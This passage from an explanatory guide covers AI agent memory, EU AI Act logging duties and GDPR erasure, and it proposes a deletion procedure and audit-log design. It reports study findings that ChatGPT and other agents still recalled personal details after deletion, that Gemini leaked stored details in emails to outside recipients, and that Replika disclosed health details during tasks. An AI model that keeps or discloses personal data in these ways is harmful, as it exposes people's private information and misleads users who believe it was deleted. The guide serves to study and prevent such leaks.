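The EU AI Act, a separate law, adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The recorded events must help people identify risks, monitor the system after release and oversee its use. Articles 19 and 26 require the system's provider and the organisation using it to keep the logs they control for a suitable period of at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise.

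These articles don't require a firm to keep every conversation. An agent that orders pallets would probably not be high-risk, but one that ranks job applicants or evaluates employees generally would be. If the purchasing agent began scoring Omar's performance from his approvals, the firm would have to reconsider the agent's classification.

The EU AI Act's logging duties do not apply yet. They were due to begin for many systems on 2 August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them with an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The amended *Article 113* sets the starting date at 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment. For AI in regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The timeline lists delays in preparing technical standards as one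 reason for the postponement. Until the logging duties begin, a firm can't cite them as a reason to refuse erasure under the GDPR, which already applies.

### Memory in ChatGPT and Claude

ChatGPT and Claude both store memories separately from chats. The table is based on the October 2026 version of OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* and the August version of Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*. Anthropic has moved most users to a new kind of memory, but its documentation still describes an older one for some Enterprise customers.

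| | ChatGPT | Claude, new memory | Claude, older memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it keeps | Chats and separate saved memories; it may also use files and connected apps | Chats and separate entries, sorted by topic | Chats and a summary of them |
| When it summarises | Continually, in the improved version | Saves entries during the chat; each project also has a summary | Every 24 hours |
| What users can see and edit | Saved memories and a high-level summary | Every topic | The whole summary |
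| After a user deletes a chat | A saved memory made from it can remain | Entries made from it remain | The summary drops its content within 24 hours |

To remove a saved memory completely from ChatGPT, a user has to delete the memory, the chat where it first came up, and any copies in files or connected apps. The "Don't mention this again" option makes ChatGPT less likely to refer to something but doesn't delete the source. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days for safety and debugging.

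Claude's older memory suited erasure better, because deleting the source also updated the summary. With the new version, users have to find and delete the entries themselves. By default, the new memory leaves out sensitive topics such as health, and Anthropic says it never saves some details, including government ID and financial account numbers. In workplace accounts, Anthropic doesn't log members' edits to their memories, so an employer's auditor could not use logs to find out who changed an entry.

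Jarin and colleagues tested what users can see and delete in AI agents' memory. In June and July 2026, they gave five commercial agents the details of fictional people, covering 83 attributes such as income and medical conditions. After deleting the chats, they found evidence that ChatGPT had stored 80.7% of the attributes, but its visible memory summary showed only 39.8%. OpenAI acknowledges that the summary can omit things, so users can't treat it as a complete list.

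The researchers then deleted the memories too, waited 48 hours and asked about each attribute directly. The table covers details that came up naturally in conversation. It shows the share of answers that revealed the right detail before and after this second deletion.

| Agent | Chats deleted | Chats and memories deleted |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 35.0% | 26.7% |
| Copilot | 24.8% | 23.8% |
| Gemini | 10.3% | 0.0% |
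| Claude | 10.1% | 0.6% |

These figures may overstate what remained permanently. OpenAI warns that deletion can take time to propagate. A model can also guess some attributes, such as gender, although the researchers chose unusual values where they could. Copilot's rate was 1.9% in a second set of tests, in which the details came from pasted text containing words such as "remember", so deletion may have worked on some accounts and not others. But ChatGPT's rate was similar in both sets of tests, which makes a one-off failure less likely.

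### A procedure for deletion

To delete a detail, the firm first traces it as it would for a correction, but it can't keep the old version marked as a mistake. For Elena's operation, the steps are as follows.

1. **Find the sources.** Confirm who is asking and whether the request covers the operation or everything about her. Search for her name, job title and dates of absence, since a message about "the usual approver" may not name her.
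2. **Find the derived records.** Follow links to summaries, lessons, embeddings, search indexes, cached answers and earlier versions. Search the whole store as well, because the links are often incomplete. Withdraw everything affected from use.
3. **Delete or recompute.** Pause background consolidation so that it can't copy the detail from an old summary. Remove the detail from the sources, rebuild the summaries and lessons from the cleaned text, and recompute the embeddings.
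4. **Test the result.** Ask about the operation directly and indirectly, and set tasks that might bring it up, such as planning Elena's return to work. Then search the stored text. Finally, give a model all the surviving records about her absence and ask what they imply.
5. **Record the deletion.** Note the request number, the date, the identifiers of the deleted records, the stores searched, the person responsible and whether the tests passed. Leave out the deleted content.

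The fourth step needs several kinds of question because each can reveal different details. Jarin and colleagues found that Replika, a companion app, disclosed no health details when asked directly but did so every time a task called for them. The tests should run in a session that can't write to memory, because otherwise the question "Did Elena have an operation?" could put the detail back into memory.

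The note in the last step can also reveal the deleted sentence. If the note contains a fingerprint of a short sentence, someone could compute fingerprints for likely versions ("Elena had surgery", "Elena is pregnant") and see which one matches. Using a random record number instead of a fingerprint avoids this.

Deleted details can return from outside the store. If someone restores an old backup, the system should use the deletion notes to remove those records again before the agent reads them. If the agent still has access to the manager's mailbox, it may find the original message and store it again. Other people may also have copies. In one of Jarin and colleagues' tests, Gemini revealed stored personal details in emails to outside recipients 31.9% of the time. Under Article 19 of the GDPR, a firm must tell recipients of the data about an erasure unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate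 effort.

### Keeping an audit trail after erasure

Ding and colleagues say that a memory should always allow records to be traced to their sources, and that deleting a record should always extend to the records derived from it. It is hard to follow both rules when the log cannot be altered, but a designer can reduce the conflict in several ways.

One option is to encrypt each person's data with a separate key and destroy the key when that person asks for erasure. If the log's fingerprints cover the encrypted text, the chain stays intact, although nobody can read the entry. But many messages concern several people. Elena's key could encrypt only the part about the operation, but if it encrypted the whole message, destroying it would also erase the record of Omar's authority. The agent also needs readable text to search and summarise. Anthropic's chat search, for example, doesn't work for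 organisations that manage their own encryption keys. Readable copies may therefore exist in an index or a cache. A surviving copy of the key would undo the erasure, and destroying the wrong key would permanently lose evidence. The GDPR doesn't state whether destroying a key counts as erasure, so a firm should get legal advice before relying on it.

Retention limits are simpler. A firm might keep ordinary conversations for 90 days and order approvals for several years. This leaves less data that anyone can leak or ask to have erased. But with a fixed date, the firm may delete the Bolt instruction while it is still in force, or evidence just before a dispute begins. A fixed date also doesn't help with an erasure request that arrives on day ten. Derived records need their own limits, because a summary can otherwise remain after its source is deleted, as entries in Claude's new memory do when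 a chat expires.

Redaction keeps the rest of the record useful. An auditor can still get what they need from "[redacted] is off until May, so Omar is approving suppliers," and in the Workday tests redaction worked as well as deleting the text. But anyone who knows the firm could probably identify the usual approver, and a separate message about flowers sent to a hospital could reveal why that person is away. Automatic redaction may also miss paraphrases.

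A workable design combines these methods. The permanent log records the time, the model version, the action and random identifiers for the people and records involved. The exact text that reached the model, and the model's stated interpretation of it, are kept for a limited time in a separate encrypted store. The log also holds a fingerprint of each text, computed from the text and a long random number stored with it. While the text and number both exist, an auditor can verify that nobody has changed the text. After the firm erases both, the log's chain remains valid, and nobody can use the fingerprint to test guesses about what the text said.

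When it writes the log, the firm should separate the facts it must keep from private details. In Elena's case, a field stating that Omar had temporary authority to approve suppliers until May would let the firm erase the manager's message and still justify the approvals. Because the field is an interpretation made at writing, someone should check that it names the right Omar before the firm deletes the message.
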